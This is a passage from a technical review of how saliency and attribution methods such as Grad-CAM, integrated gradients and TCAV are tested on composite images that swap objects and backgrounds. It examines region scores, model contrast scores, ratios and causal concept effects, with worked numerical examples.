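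The drop in accuracy from the original photographs to MIXED-RAND includes the damage from cutting and pasting as well as the effect of changing the background. Kuhn and colleagues describe LeVLJEPA as the least sensitive to backgrounds because it has the smallest such drop. Comparing MIXED-SAME with MIXED-RAND controls for the damage, and SigLIP then has the smallest gap, although a difference of 0.2 points is too small to mean much.

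Extensive pretraining doesn't reliably help either. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), transformers with advanced pretraining such as DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, had larger BG-gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. A two-stage model that masks out part of the image had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 models and measured their "object focus" by replacing image backgrounds with those of other classes. Models trained without labels, with only their last layer then trained on ImageNet, had less object focus than ordinary supervised models. Yet earlier research had found that the attention maps of transformers trained without labels, which show how strongly the network weights different parts of the image internally, closely follow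 the outlines of objects. Hesse and colleagues conclude that attention maps may not be reliable explanations.

*How Far Is Too Far?* found something similar inside ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches. In some composites that the network misclassified, many of the patches, read individually, indicated the right object. The right class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. Looking only for evidence of the object inside the network would have turned up plenty, even though the final answer did not match it.

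The same paper tested six representative models on backgrounds with the object removed. On average, the models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time, while guessing among the 1,000 possible classes would give 0.1%. Placing objects on plain or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs.

Reliance on the background also varies widely between classes. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared the accuracy of 20 classifiers with their accuracy on the same objects on grey. Buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 percentage points, but clouds lowered it by only 4. No background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. An average over all classes would hide this variation, and a heatmap that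 marks the background could be correct for an airplane but wrong for a dog.

Classifiers partly share these weaknesses. Li used the 20 classifiers to find the hardest way of assigning one background to each kind of object, then tested that assignment on new photographs with 14 other classifiers. Their accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference.

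### Vision-language models

CLIP and SigLIP can also classify images by comparing them with written class names. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, made 23,176 Waterbirds composites in which each bird keeps its position and size while the background changes. They measured the change in the margin, which is the score of the class the model originally chose minus the score of the other class. The margin can shrink a lot before the answer changes, so measuring it reveals effects that don't change accuracy.

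They also included a control. Replacing one forest with another changes the margin too, for reasons that have nothing to do with land and water. They therefore divided the average change from swapping land and water by the average change from swapping two backgrounds of the same type:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|d_{\text{swap}}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|d_{\text{control}}|}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the type of background doesn't matter. With bird species as the class names, the ratios were 1.67 for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 for a CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, and 1.39 for SigLIP. So all three models respond to the type of background, but much of the raw effect of a swap comes from replacing one picture with another.

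Vision-language models differ in whether the background helps them recognise objects. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA recognised 62% of objects in full scenes and 71% with the background masked out, while InternVL fell from 91% to 76%. Telling a model to ignore the background doesn't establish that it does so. When Roder and Schweighofer gave Qwen3-VL this instruction on Waterbirds, it scored 86.5% overall but only 70.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. The gap could mean that the model still used the background, although some birds may be harder to recognise than others.

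Such a model may also rely on neither region. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object that a question asked about with a different one, so a model relying on the object should never answer "yes". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. The rest of the scene or the question itself may have suggested the missing object. A heatmap covers only the image, so it cannot show the question's influence.

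### Altered images may be unfamiliar

BAM's removal test also uses images unlike the training data. The object classifier had never seen an object on plain grey or a scene without an object. This doesn't undermine Yang and Kim's result, because unfamiliar images should lower accuracy, and the classifier's accuracy rose. But if a network trained on Waterbirds does worse when grey replaces the lake, it may have relied on the lake, or it may just handle grey badly.

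Grey is also not the same as having no background. In BAM, grey is better than a random scene, and Li found no new background that reliably beat grey. But in *How Far Is Too Far?*, accuracy was lower on plain backgrounds than in the object's original surroundings. So whether a plain background seems to help or hurt depends on the image the experimenter starts from.

One precaution is to try several fills. *How Far Is Too Far?* found little difference between black, white and random noise, and *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) provides objects on all three, as well as on real scenes and textures. Another precaution is to paste each object back onto its own surroundings, so any change in the model's answer must come from the editing. Li used this check to exclude every classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. This removed 2 of the 20 held-out classifiers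 on the first set of photographs and 6 on the second. Swapping one real scene for another avoids the unfamiliar fill.

### When either region is enough, or both are necessary

Some problems remain even with perfect editing. Suppose a network gives a score between 0 and 1 for "waterbird", and an experimenter can show it a gull on a lake, the gull alone, the lake alone, or neither. The table gives the scores for five imaginary networks. The last two columns measure the gull's effect in two ways: how much removing it from the full picture lowers the score, and how much adding it to an empty picture raises the score.

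| The network relies on | Gull only | Lake only | Both | Neither | Fall without gull | Rise with gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the gull | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the lake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half on each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All five networks give the full picture the same score. For the first three, the two measures agree. If either region is enough, removing the gull changes nothing because the lake is still there, but adding the gull to an empty picture raises the score to 1. If the network needs both regions, removing the gull lowers the score to 0, but adding it to an empty picture changes nothing.

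The gull and the lake matter equally within the picture in both of these cases, so there is no basis for a heatmap to rank one above the other. Comparing networks is harder because the order depends on the test. If we measure the effect of removing the gull, it matters most to the network that needs both regions, less to the one that relies half on each, and not at all to the one for which either region is enough. Measuring the effect of adding the gull reverses that order. There is no relative ground truth for a heatmap until someone decides whether it should reflect removal or addition.

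Saliency methods measure different things. For the network that accepts either region, occlusion gives the gull a score of zero when the patch is large enough to hide it completely, and the same is true of the lake. Integrated gradients, with the empty picture as its baseline, must give the two regions scores that sum to 1, because of completeness. The two heatmaps would look quite different even though both methods worked correctly.

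Real networks have this kind of redundancy. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L correctly classifies 84.1% of images of the object on black and 43.6% of images of the background alone. These add up to 127.7%, so if both test sets show the same photographs, either part alone must be enough for at least 27.7% of them. The per-image categories above hide these cases because *Noise or Signal* counts the background as irrelevant when the object and the background would each give the right answer.

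Whether a model uses the background can depend on how clearly the object is visible. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that removing the background helped vision-language models when the object was clear, but that they could use hints from the background when the object was masked. The "both required" category appears to contain the opposite case, because the network gets the photograph right but fails with the object or the background alone.

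Yang and Kim point out that tests based on removing the highest-scoring pixels assume a unique set of important features, which may not exist. BAM largely avoids this problem because the scene doesn't predict the object's label and so can't substitute for the object. The object classifier also doesn't need the object and scene together, as its 93.1% accuracy on grey backgrounds shows. In Waterbirds and in ordinary photographs, where the background predicts the label, an experimenter needs all four outputs for an image before calling its heatmap wrong.

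## How to turn a heatmap into a score for each region

Measuring reliance gives one number for the object and one for the background, but a heatmap has a value for every pixel, which makes 50,176 values for an image of 224 by 224. To compare the two, an experimenter has to reduce the heatmap to one number per region. Yang and Kim take the average. If $e(f,x)$ is the heatmap for model $f$ and image $x$, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $I_c$ is a mask that equals 1 on the pixels of region $c$ and 0 elsewhere, the region score is

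$$g_c(f,x) = \frac{\sum e(f,x)\odot I_c}{\sum I_c}$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies heatmap and mask pixel by pixel, so the top line adds up the heatmap inside the region and the bottom line counts the region's pixels. Averaging over a set of images $X$ gives

$$G_c(f,X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_c(f,x_i)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the images in $X$ that the model classifies correctly. Yang and Kim leave out the rest so that the classifier's mistakes don't count against the heatmap method. This costs little in BAM, where both classifiers are right more than 90% of the time. On Waterbirds it would throw out the gulls in forests that a lake-reliant network gets wrong, and those images show its reliance most clearly. Adhikari and Mopuri (2024), in *Lost in Context*, found that the background's share of the heatmap on ImageNet-9 was about 20% higher in misclassified images, so an average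 over correct answers can make the background look less important than it is.

### Choices that come before the average

The experimenter first has to choose a class, because a heatmap explains one class score at a time. For a correctly classified image, the true class and the model's answer are the same. If a network calls a woodpecker on a lake a waterbird, the experimenter needs the heatmap for "waterbird" to explain the mistake. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) explains the raw class scores, not the probabilities that a network computes from them. A probability depends on all the class scores, so a pixel can raise the probability of "waterbird" just by lowering the score for "landbird".

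The score also depends on how negative values are handled. In the heatmap for "waterbird", the woodpecker's pixels may be mostly negative. Keeping only positive values then gives the woodpecker a score near zero, while taking absolute values gives it a high one. Yang and Kim keep only positive values because they are looking for features that a heatmap wrongly marks as important. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) does the same to compare methods fairly, since Grad-CAM and its relatives produce no negative values. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) takes absolute values because it tests which regions influence the output, whether positively or negatively.

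Reliance is the size of the change in the output, in either direction, so absolute values match it better. But they prevent noise from cancelling. Two neighbouring pixels with values of +0.5 and −0.5 add up to 0, while their absolute values add up to 1. For integrated gradients, taking absolute values also breaks completeness, so the values no longer add up to the change in the output.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, average the share of positive values that falls inside the object and the share of negative values that falls outside it. For gradients, integrated gradients and a related method, the result was between 0.495 and 0.504 for all 11 networks on all three datasets. A heatmap scores 0.5 whenever the same share $s$ of its positive and negative values falls on the object, because the average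 is then $(s + (1-s))/2$. This is true even if the heatmap lies entirely on the object. So although Cedro and Chlebus treat 0.5 as the score of a random heatmap, these results show that the signs carried almost no information about the region, not that the heatmaps were random.

Before scaling, Yang and Kim cap the heatmap at its 99th percentile, so the brightest 1% of pixels all get the same value. Without a cap, one extreme pixel would push all the others towards zero. But capping can also reverse the order of the regions. For example, suppose a gull covers 20% of the image and its beak covers 0.5%. The heatmap is 10 on the beak, 0 on the rest of the gull and 0.1 on the background. The gull's mean is 0.25, above the background's 0.1. The 99th percentile is 0.1, so capping lowers the beak to 0.1 and the gull's mean to 0.0025. The background now scores 40 times higher than the gull. A cap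 at the 99.9th percentile, as in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), would keep the beak at 10.

Scaling each heatmap to between 0 and 1 removes differences in units. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values, then sets the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. If negative values remained, a pixel with no influence would fall somewhere in the middle of the scale.

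Scaling also makes a region's score depend on values outside the region. Suppose the object's raw values average 3 in the heatmaps from two networks, and the lowest value in both heatmaps is 0. If the highest value, which falls in the background, is 10 in one heatmap and 5 in the other, the object scores 0.3 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

Scaling also doesn't make different methods comparable. Li and colleagues report average object scores for eBAM's object classifier, a ResNet-50, of 0.050 for guided backpropagation, 0.090 for the gradient and 0.754 for Grad-CAM. A gradient map has a few bright specks, so most of its pixels are far below the maximum. Grad-CAM produces a smooth blob that puts much of the object close to the maximum. The gap of 0.66 between the gradient and Grad-CAM is therefore weak evidence of which method is right.

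For a fair test, the experimenter should fix the heatmap processing beforehand or choose it on separate images. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) compared several thresholds below which to discard heatmap values, and chose the 99th percentile for brain scans and the 95th for ordinary photographs because these gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. Choosing the threshold by its scores is reasonable for finding out how well a method can do.

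### Mean or share?

Even with a finished heatmap, the order of object and background can depend on how the experimenter adds up the pixels. Take an object that covers a fifth of the image:

| | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the image | 20% | 80% |
| Region score (mean) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Part of the image × mean | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Attribution share | 43% | 57% |

The object's mean is three times the background's, but the background has the larger attribution share. Both scores are calculated correctly. The mean measures how bright a typical pixel in a region is, while the attribution share measures the fraction of the heatmap's total value that falls in that region.

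If the object covers a fraction $a$ of the image, it gets more than half of the total only if

$$\frac{g_{object}}{g_{background}} > \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If the object covers 20% of the image, its pixels have to be on average more than four times as bright as the background's for the object to get more than half of the heatmap's total. With a mean brightness of 0.30 for the object and 0.10 for the background, the object gets 43% of the total at 20% coverage and 56% at 30% coverage.

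The share is often the better score for ranking two regions of one image by how much the model relies on them. In a linear model, the effect of replacing a region is the sum of its pixels' contributions, so a wide lake with faint values can matter more than a small gull with bright ones. This argument applies to methods whose values are contributions, such as integrated gradients, but not to plain gradients, which don't add up to the effect of removing anything.

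BAM mostly avoids the problem because it compares the same pixels in two models or two versions of an image. The area is the same in both, so the mean and the total rank them the same way. The share can rank them differently because it also depends on the rest of the heatmap.

Scaling can change which region has the larger share, but not which has the higher mean. If the lowest pixel value in the example were 0.05, scaling would subtract 0.05 from every pixel, leaving means of 0.25 and 0.05. The object would still have the higher mean, but its share would rise from 43% to 56%, putting it first by both measures.

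This share has been used for some time under various names. *On the notion of missingness* calls the share outside the mask the "false positive attribution rate", a name that fits only if the model relies on what is inside the mask. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) divides the total attribution outside an object's bounding box by the total inside it to measure how much a network uses context. For airplanes and sheep, most of the attribution was inside the box.

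The choice between mean and share also affects conclusions about object size. Adhikari and Mopuri found that the background's share was similar for objects covering 30 to 50% of the image and for objects covering less than 20%, and concluded that size has little effect on how a model uses context. But suppose the object gets 60% of the heatmap's total at either size. An object that covers 40% of the image is then 2.25 times as bright as its background on average, while one that covers 15% is 8.5 times as bright, so size makes a big difference to the mean. Some measures are meant to remove the effect of size, such as *Attention IoU* (2025), which compares regions as different in size as hair and eyes.

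### Coarse heatmaps spill over the edge

Grad-CAM's heatmap has 7 by 7 cells in ResNet-50 and 14 by 14 in VGG16, another standard convolutional network. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell is therefore 32 pixels wide in ResNet-50 and 16 in VGG16. Suppose a square object 96 pixels wide is not lined up with the grid, and Grad-CAM highlights every cell that the object touches. In ResNet-50, the object touches 4 cells in each direction, so the highlighted square is 128 pixels wide and 44% of it lies on the background. In VGG16, the object touches 7 cells in each direction, so the highlighted square is 112 pixels wide and 27% of it lies on the background. Stretching the grid to the size of the image usually blends neighbouring cells, which blurs the edge further.

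This spill has little effect on the object's mean, which only includes pixels inside the mask, but it lowers the object's share. Grad-CAM can therefore score very well on the first measure and poorly on the second. In Li and colleagues' ResNet-50, it had the highest object score of the five methods they tested but came last on their model contrast ratio, which compares shares. They attribute this to its coarse edges. In VGG16, which has a finer grid, it came second on that ratio.

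Coarse heatmaps distort the scores of small regions most. In one of Cedro and Chlebus's datasets, doctors had marked collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the average marked area was 709 pixels. One cell of Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels, so even if Grad-CAM highlighted only the right cell, about 30% of the highlight would fall outside an average-sized mask.

An experimenter can reduce the effect by leaving a strip around the object's edge out of both regions. *Attribution Through the Decoder* separates plants from their surroundings with such a band, made by growing and shrinking the plant's outline by 6 pixels. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the band would have to be much wider because each heatmap cell is 32 pixels across, and a small object might fall entirely within it.

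### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of the network, from the final convolutional layer to the class score. Gradient methods usually go back to the pixels, which is harder. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested how much of the difference between methods comes from how far back they go. They put four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class they were explaining. A uniform heatmap would score 25%.

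Integrated gradients and gradient times input did poorly at the pixels, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. When Rao and colleagues applied them at the final convolutional layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over these methods therefore came mostly from the layer at which it was applied.

The methods still differed in another test, in which Rao and colleagues cut the network's connections so that only one photograph could affect a given class score, and put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner. Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages gradients over the whole grid and so can't distinguish them. Integrated gradients and gradient times input almost never highlighted the disconnected photograph. This result matters more than the first for a test of false positives, because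 the disconnected photograph could not have influenced the output.

A comparison on composites should include at least one gradient method at Grad-CAM's layer. Plain gradients are unsuitable for this in ResNets, because the network averages over the whole grid right after the final convolutional layer, so every cell has the same gradient. The alternative is to blur the pixel-level maps. In VGG19, heavily blurred integrated gradients scored higher on the photograph grids than Grad-CAM at the final layer, but blurring also spread some attribution into neighbouring photographs.

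### The random-mask baseline

A region score of 0.30 is hard to interpret unless we know what score an arbitrary region would get. Yang and Kim therefore repeat their comparison of the object classifier and the scene classifier with a random mask instead of the object's mask. If one network's heatmaps are brighter everywhere, the random region's score will also differ between the networks. Only a difference larger than the random region's can be attributed to the object.

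In the 20% example, a mask of randomly chosen pixels has an expected mean of 0.14, the average of the whole heatmap, and the object's mean of 0.30 is 2.1 times that. A random mask of the object's size has an expected share of 20%, and the object's share of 43% is also 2.1 times the baseline. The background is at 0.7 times the baseline by either measure. Dividing by the baseline makes mean and share agree because it corrects for area, but the resulting score, like the mean, describes a region's typical pixels. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, plot a region's share against its area, which keeps both pieces of information and places random heatmaps on the diagonal.

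A region's score can look high or low depending on the baseline it is compared with. Adhikari and Mopuri were surprised that plain black backgrounds still received over 30% of the attribution. But they had selected images in which the background covered more than 30% of the pixels, so a uniform heatmap would also have given it over 30%. Their result shows that the methods assign attribution to empty areas, but not that they assign a disproportionate share.

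Scattered random pixels are a weak control for a heatmap made of smooth blobs. Moving the object's own mask to another place in the image gives a better control because it keeps the mask's size and shape. On ImageNet-9, a heatmap that always brightens the centre would still score the object higher than a randomly placed mask, but using the object mask from a different image can guard against this. No choice of mask can show that a method highlights the object whether or not the network uses it, so detecting this requires a second network for which the same object matters less.

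## Comparing two models on the same image

A scene classifier trained on BAM doesn't need the pasted dog, so a correct heatmap gives the dog a low region score. This alone would be a poor test, because a method that scores every pixel zero would pass it perfectly. Yang and Kim therefore apply each method to a second network, one that does need the dog, and subtract the two scores:

$$\text{MCS} = G_c(f_1, X) - G_c(f_2, X)$$

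Here $G_c$ is the average region score defined above, $c$ is the object's region, $f_1$ is the network in which the object matters more, and $f_2$ is the one in which it matters less. The difference is the model contrast score (MCS). In the main comparison, $f_1$ is BAM's object classifier and $f_2$ is its scene classifier. Both networks receive the same composites, so only the network and the answer that the heatmap explains ("dog" or "bedroom") differ.

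Five imaginary methods show what the subtraction does:

| Imaginary method | Dog's score, object classifier | Dog's score, scene classifier | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highlights any object, whatever the network | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right order, bright heatmaps | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Right order, faint heatmaps | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Right order, dog always too bright | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

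The empty heatmap and the object detector both get zero because neither depends on the network. More generally, anything a method adds to the dog's score in both networks cancels out.

Yang and Kim also argue that raw scores would be unfair because methods work on different scales, but subtracting doesn't solve that problem. The faint method separates the two networks by the same factor of nine as the bright one, yet its MCS is a tenth as large. It ranks below the method that gives 0.6 to a dog the scene classifier doesn't need.

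### BAM's ranking

Yang and Kim started every network from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and retrained all its layers on BAM. They then computed the MCS over 10,000 composites. TCAV had the highest score, with Grad-CAM close behind. SmoothGrad came third, ahead of integrated gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, which it averages. The scores stayed about the same when they changed the size and location of the objects.

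SmoothGrad may have a higher MCS than the gradient partly because of how the maps are scaled. Averaging over noisy copies smooths out the gradient map's few very bright specks. After scaling, the rest of the map would be brighter and the MCS higher, even if the proportion between the two networks stayed the same. The random-mask baseline doesn't correct for this, because it compares networks rather than methods.

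TCAV's first place is harder to interpret because TCAV doesn't produce a heatmap. Yang and Kim gave it 100 composites with dogs and 100 scenes without any object, and trained a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations for the two groups. The direction from the second group to the first served as the "dog" vector. A TCAV score is a share of images, so TCAV's MCS is a difference between two shares, while Grad-CAM's is a difference in pixel brightness. TCAV also has the advantage of being given the concept "dog" in advance, whereas a heatmap could reveal a dog that nobody had thought to test for.

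The vector may not represent dogs specifically. The two groups of images differ in whether they contain any pasted object, so the vector could partly represent a pasted object or its hard edge. Composites with birds and backpacks would have been better negative examples.

### Ten scene classifiers with more and more dogs

The object classifier and the scene classifier differ so much that a method could rank them correctly and still miss smaller differences. Yang and Kim therefore trained ten more scene classifiers, each on a set with dogs in a different share of the scene classes, from 10% to 100%. They measured how much each network relied on the dog by removing it from pictures of bamboo forests, a class that has dogs in all ten training sets.

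| Commonality $k$ | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 0.8 | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

The drop in accuracy is between 14 and 21 points up to $k = 0.6$ and close to zero from 0.7. Yang and Kim expected the dog to matter less as it became more common, and describe the drop as generally decreasing, but it looks more like a single sudden change. The first six networks show no clear order, since the drop at 0.4 is larger than the drop at 0.1. If Yang and Kim held out a tenth of each set for testing, as they did with the main dataset, each accuracy comes from about 100 pictures of bamboo forests. An accuracy of 78% then has a standard error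 of about 4 points, which is too large to reliably tell a drop of 14 from a drop of 21.

Yang and Kim computed an MCS for each network by subtracting the dog's score in the $k = 1.0$ network from its score in that network, and correlated these with the drops in accuracy. TCAV had the highest correlation, and Grad-CAM was close behind. The scores of the other methods changed much less from network to network. Guided backpropagation's scores changed least, and in their example the edges of the dog are visible in its heatmaps for every network.

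A correlation over these ten networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a method gives the dog one score in the first six networks and a lower score in the last four, with no differences within either group. Its correlation with the drops in the table would be 0.97. A method whose scores fell in equal steps across the ten networks, as the argument about commonality might suggest, would reach only 0.87. So a high correlation mostly shows that the method separates networks that use the dog from networks that don't. This is useful, but it is closer to one comparison between two groups than to ten separate confirmations.

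One advantage of the correlation over the MCS is that it stays the same when all of a method's scores are multiplied by a constant. Grad-CAM's good result here therefore can't be due merely to bright heatmaps.

It is also not obvious that the dog should matter steadily less as $k$ rises. Seeing a dog narrows the ten possible scenes to $10k$, which provides $\log_2(1/k)$ bits of information. This falls smoothly from 3.3 bits at $k = 0.1$ to 0.7 at 0.6, 0.5 at 0.7 and zero at 1.0, with no abrupt change between 0.6 and 0.7. But the absence of a dog is informative too. At $k = 0.9$ only one scene has no dogs, so a network could recognise that scene by the missing dog. If the $k = 0.9$ network had learned to do this, removing the dog from a bamboo forest should have sharply reduced its accuracy, but its accuracy didn't fall.

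Networks sometimes learn from what is missing. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) pasted letters in coloured squares onto pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a different letter for each class. When every training image had its letter, the network learned to classify any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the whole image instead of the "Z". This seems reasonable, since the network wasn't using the "Z", but a user could hardly guess from such a heatmap that the network had relied on the absence of the other two letters.

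The step at 0.7 may have occurred because a scene resembling a bamboo forest got its dogs at that point. The dog would then no longer have helped the network tell the two scenes apart. A list of the scenes that each network confused with bamboo forests could confirm this or rule it out.

### A larger rerun and the problem of scale

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of object and scene classifiers on eBAM, using the ResNet-50 and VGG16 architectures. They also tested contrastive excitation backpropagation, which passes a signal from the class output down through the network's positive weights, does the same for an artificial "not this class" output, and subtracts the second result from the first.

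They also objected to the MCS. As the faint and bright methods in the first table illustrate, it is larger for methods that produce larger values. Their alternative, the model contrast ratio (MCR), compares attribution shares instead of averages. Despite its name, it is a difference:

$$\text{MCR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\sum e(f_o,x_i)\odot I_c}{\sum e(f_o,x_i)} - \frac{\sum e(f_s,x_i)\odot I_c}{\sum e(f_s,x_i)}\right)$$

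Here $f_o$ is the object classifier and $f_s$ is the scene classifier. Li and colleagues' printed formula has $f_o$ in both terms, which would make every result zero. This is evidently a slip, because they describe comparing the two classifiers and report results well above zero. Their numerator also uses the region's average, but a share requires the region's total. With the average, the results would be thousands of times smaller than the ones they report.

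| Method | Object classifier (ResNet-50) | Scene classifier (ResNet-50) | MCS (ResNet-50) | MCR (ResNet-50) | MCS (VGG16) | MCR (VGG16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 0.205 | 0.320 | 0.693 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 0.653 | 0.231 | 0.774 |
| Gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 0.310 | 0.088 | 0.666 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.285 | 0.048 | 0.633 |
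| Guided backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.301 | 0.051 | 0.630 |

The gradient's result shows how serious the objection is. The gradient could not have matched Grad-CAM's MCS of 0.492, however well it distinguished the two networks. Its average score for the object in the object classifier is 0.090, so even if it had given the object zero in the scene classifier, its MCS would have been only 0.090, less than a fifth of Grad-CAM's.

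On the MCR, Grad-CAM falls from first place to last for ResNet-50. This result isn't fair either, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes the highlight spill over the object's edge. In the previous section's example, 44% of the highlight fell on the background, so the MCR would have been at most 0.56 even if none of the scene classifier's highlight had fallen on the object.

The object's region score in the object classifier can also be divided by its region score in the scene classifier, instead of subtracting one from the other. A constant factor cancels in this ratio, and highlights outside the mask don't affect it. In ResNet-50, the ratio is 11.7 for contrastive excitation backpropagation, 4.7 for the gradient, 2.9 for Grad-CAM, 2.6 for integrated gradients and 1.9 for guided backpropagation. In VGG16, it is 8.7 for contrastive excitation backpropagation, 6.7 for guided backpropagation,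 5.8 for the gradient, 3.8 for Grad-CAM and 2.5 for integrated gradients. A score close to zero in the scene classifier can make the ratio enormous, so these figures can't show which method is best. But they suggest that Grad-CAM's large lead on the MCS is mostly due to its bright heatmaps.

Guided backpropagation barely distinguished the networks in BAM. In eBAM, it had the smallest factor for ResNet-50 but the second largest for VGG16, so its poor record on the MCS may depend on the architecture.

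The most secure result is that all five methods gave the object a higher average score, and a larger share, in the object classifier than in the scene classifier, for both architectures. Which method shows this difference best depends on the measure. Li and colleagues also saw the ranking change when they varied the settings while keeping the architecture and the measure the same.

Neither study computed contrast scores for perturbation methods such as occlusion and RISE. Li and colleagues left these methods out because running them on eBAM's large validation set would have taken too long, though a few thousand images would probably have been enough for a comparison.

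### Checking TCAV against a measured effect

MCS only requires a method to put two networks in the right order. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) measures the size of an object's effect in each network and compares TCAV with that measurement. Been Kim co-wrote this paper too.

They define the causal concept effect as the average change in a network's output when someone adds a concept to an image and leaves everything else the same:

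$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

The "do" means that the experimenter adds the concept $C$ to the image or removes it, instead of comparing images that happened to have it with images that didn't. This is difficult for most concepts. It is hard, for example, to turn a photograph of a male doctor into an otherwise identical photograph of a female doctor, so Goyal and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a generative model could approximate the effect. With composites, the experimenter can easily measure the effect exactly by running the network on the same scene with and without the pasted object.

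They built composites from the same sources as BAM, but with only two scene classes, bathrooms and showers, and a single object that always had the same size and position. They varied how often the object appeared in each class and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. The table gives the object's effect on the output for "bathroom". The last column doubles the TCAV score and subtracts 1, so that its neutral value of 0.5 becomes zero.

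| Object in bathrooms | Object in showers | Measured effect | TCAV | TCAV rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.328 | 0.944 | 0.888 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.604 | 0.988 | 0.976 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.694 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

TCAV puts all four networks in the right order. The MCS between the last network and the first would be 0.277, which has the right sign, so TCAV would pass. But a user who had only the first network would see a score of 0.723 and probably conclude that the object matters a great deal, even though adding it changes the output by 0.13 on average. Rescaling lowers the score to 0.446, which is still more than three times the measured effect.

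The TCAV scores also bunch near the top. Between the second and fourth networks, the measured effect more than doubles, from 0.328 to 0.694, while the TCAV score rises only from 0.944 to 1.000. Any method whose scores rise whenever reliance rises will order networks correctly, however distorted the scores are. Because the MCS measures this ordering, a method can do well on it and still exaggerate an object's importance in every network.

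In a simpler experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, in images where the bar's colour was correlated with its orientation. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red, colour had no measured effect on the network, but TCAV gave it a score of 0.76. When those proportions were 90% and 10%, colour still had no effect, but its TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suggest that TCAV was responding to the correlation in the data.

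They chose bathrooms and showers because these two scenes were the easiest to confuse. When the scenes were easy to tell apart, the networks learned to ignore the object and its effect was zero. This supports the earlier guess about bamboo forests, since a dog would then matter only when it helps separate scenes that look alike.

BAM's networks did come to rely on the dog at low commonality, even though most of BAM's scenes look quite different from one another. The networks' earlier training may have made a difference, because a network that already recognises dogs may learn to use them more easily than one that already recognises places. Yang and Kim began with networks trained on ImageNet, which has more than a hundred dog breeds among its classes, while Goyal and colleagues began with a network that could already recognise 365 kinds of place.

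### Why counting signs exaggerates

TCAV counts the images for which a step towards the concept raises the class score, regardless of the size of the increase. Kim and colleagues noted this when they introduced the method, and mentioned that one could also use the sizes. The score of 0.723 for the object in bathrooms therefore measures how often the object helps, so it isn't a wrong estimate of the measured effect of 0.13, which is how much the object helps.

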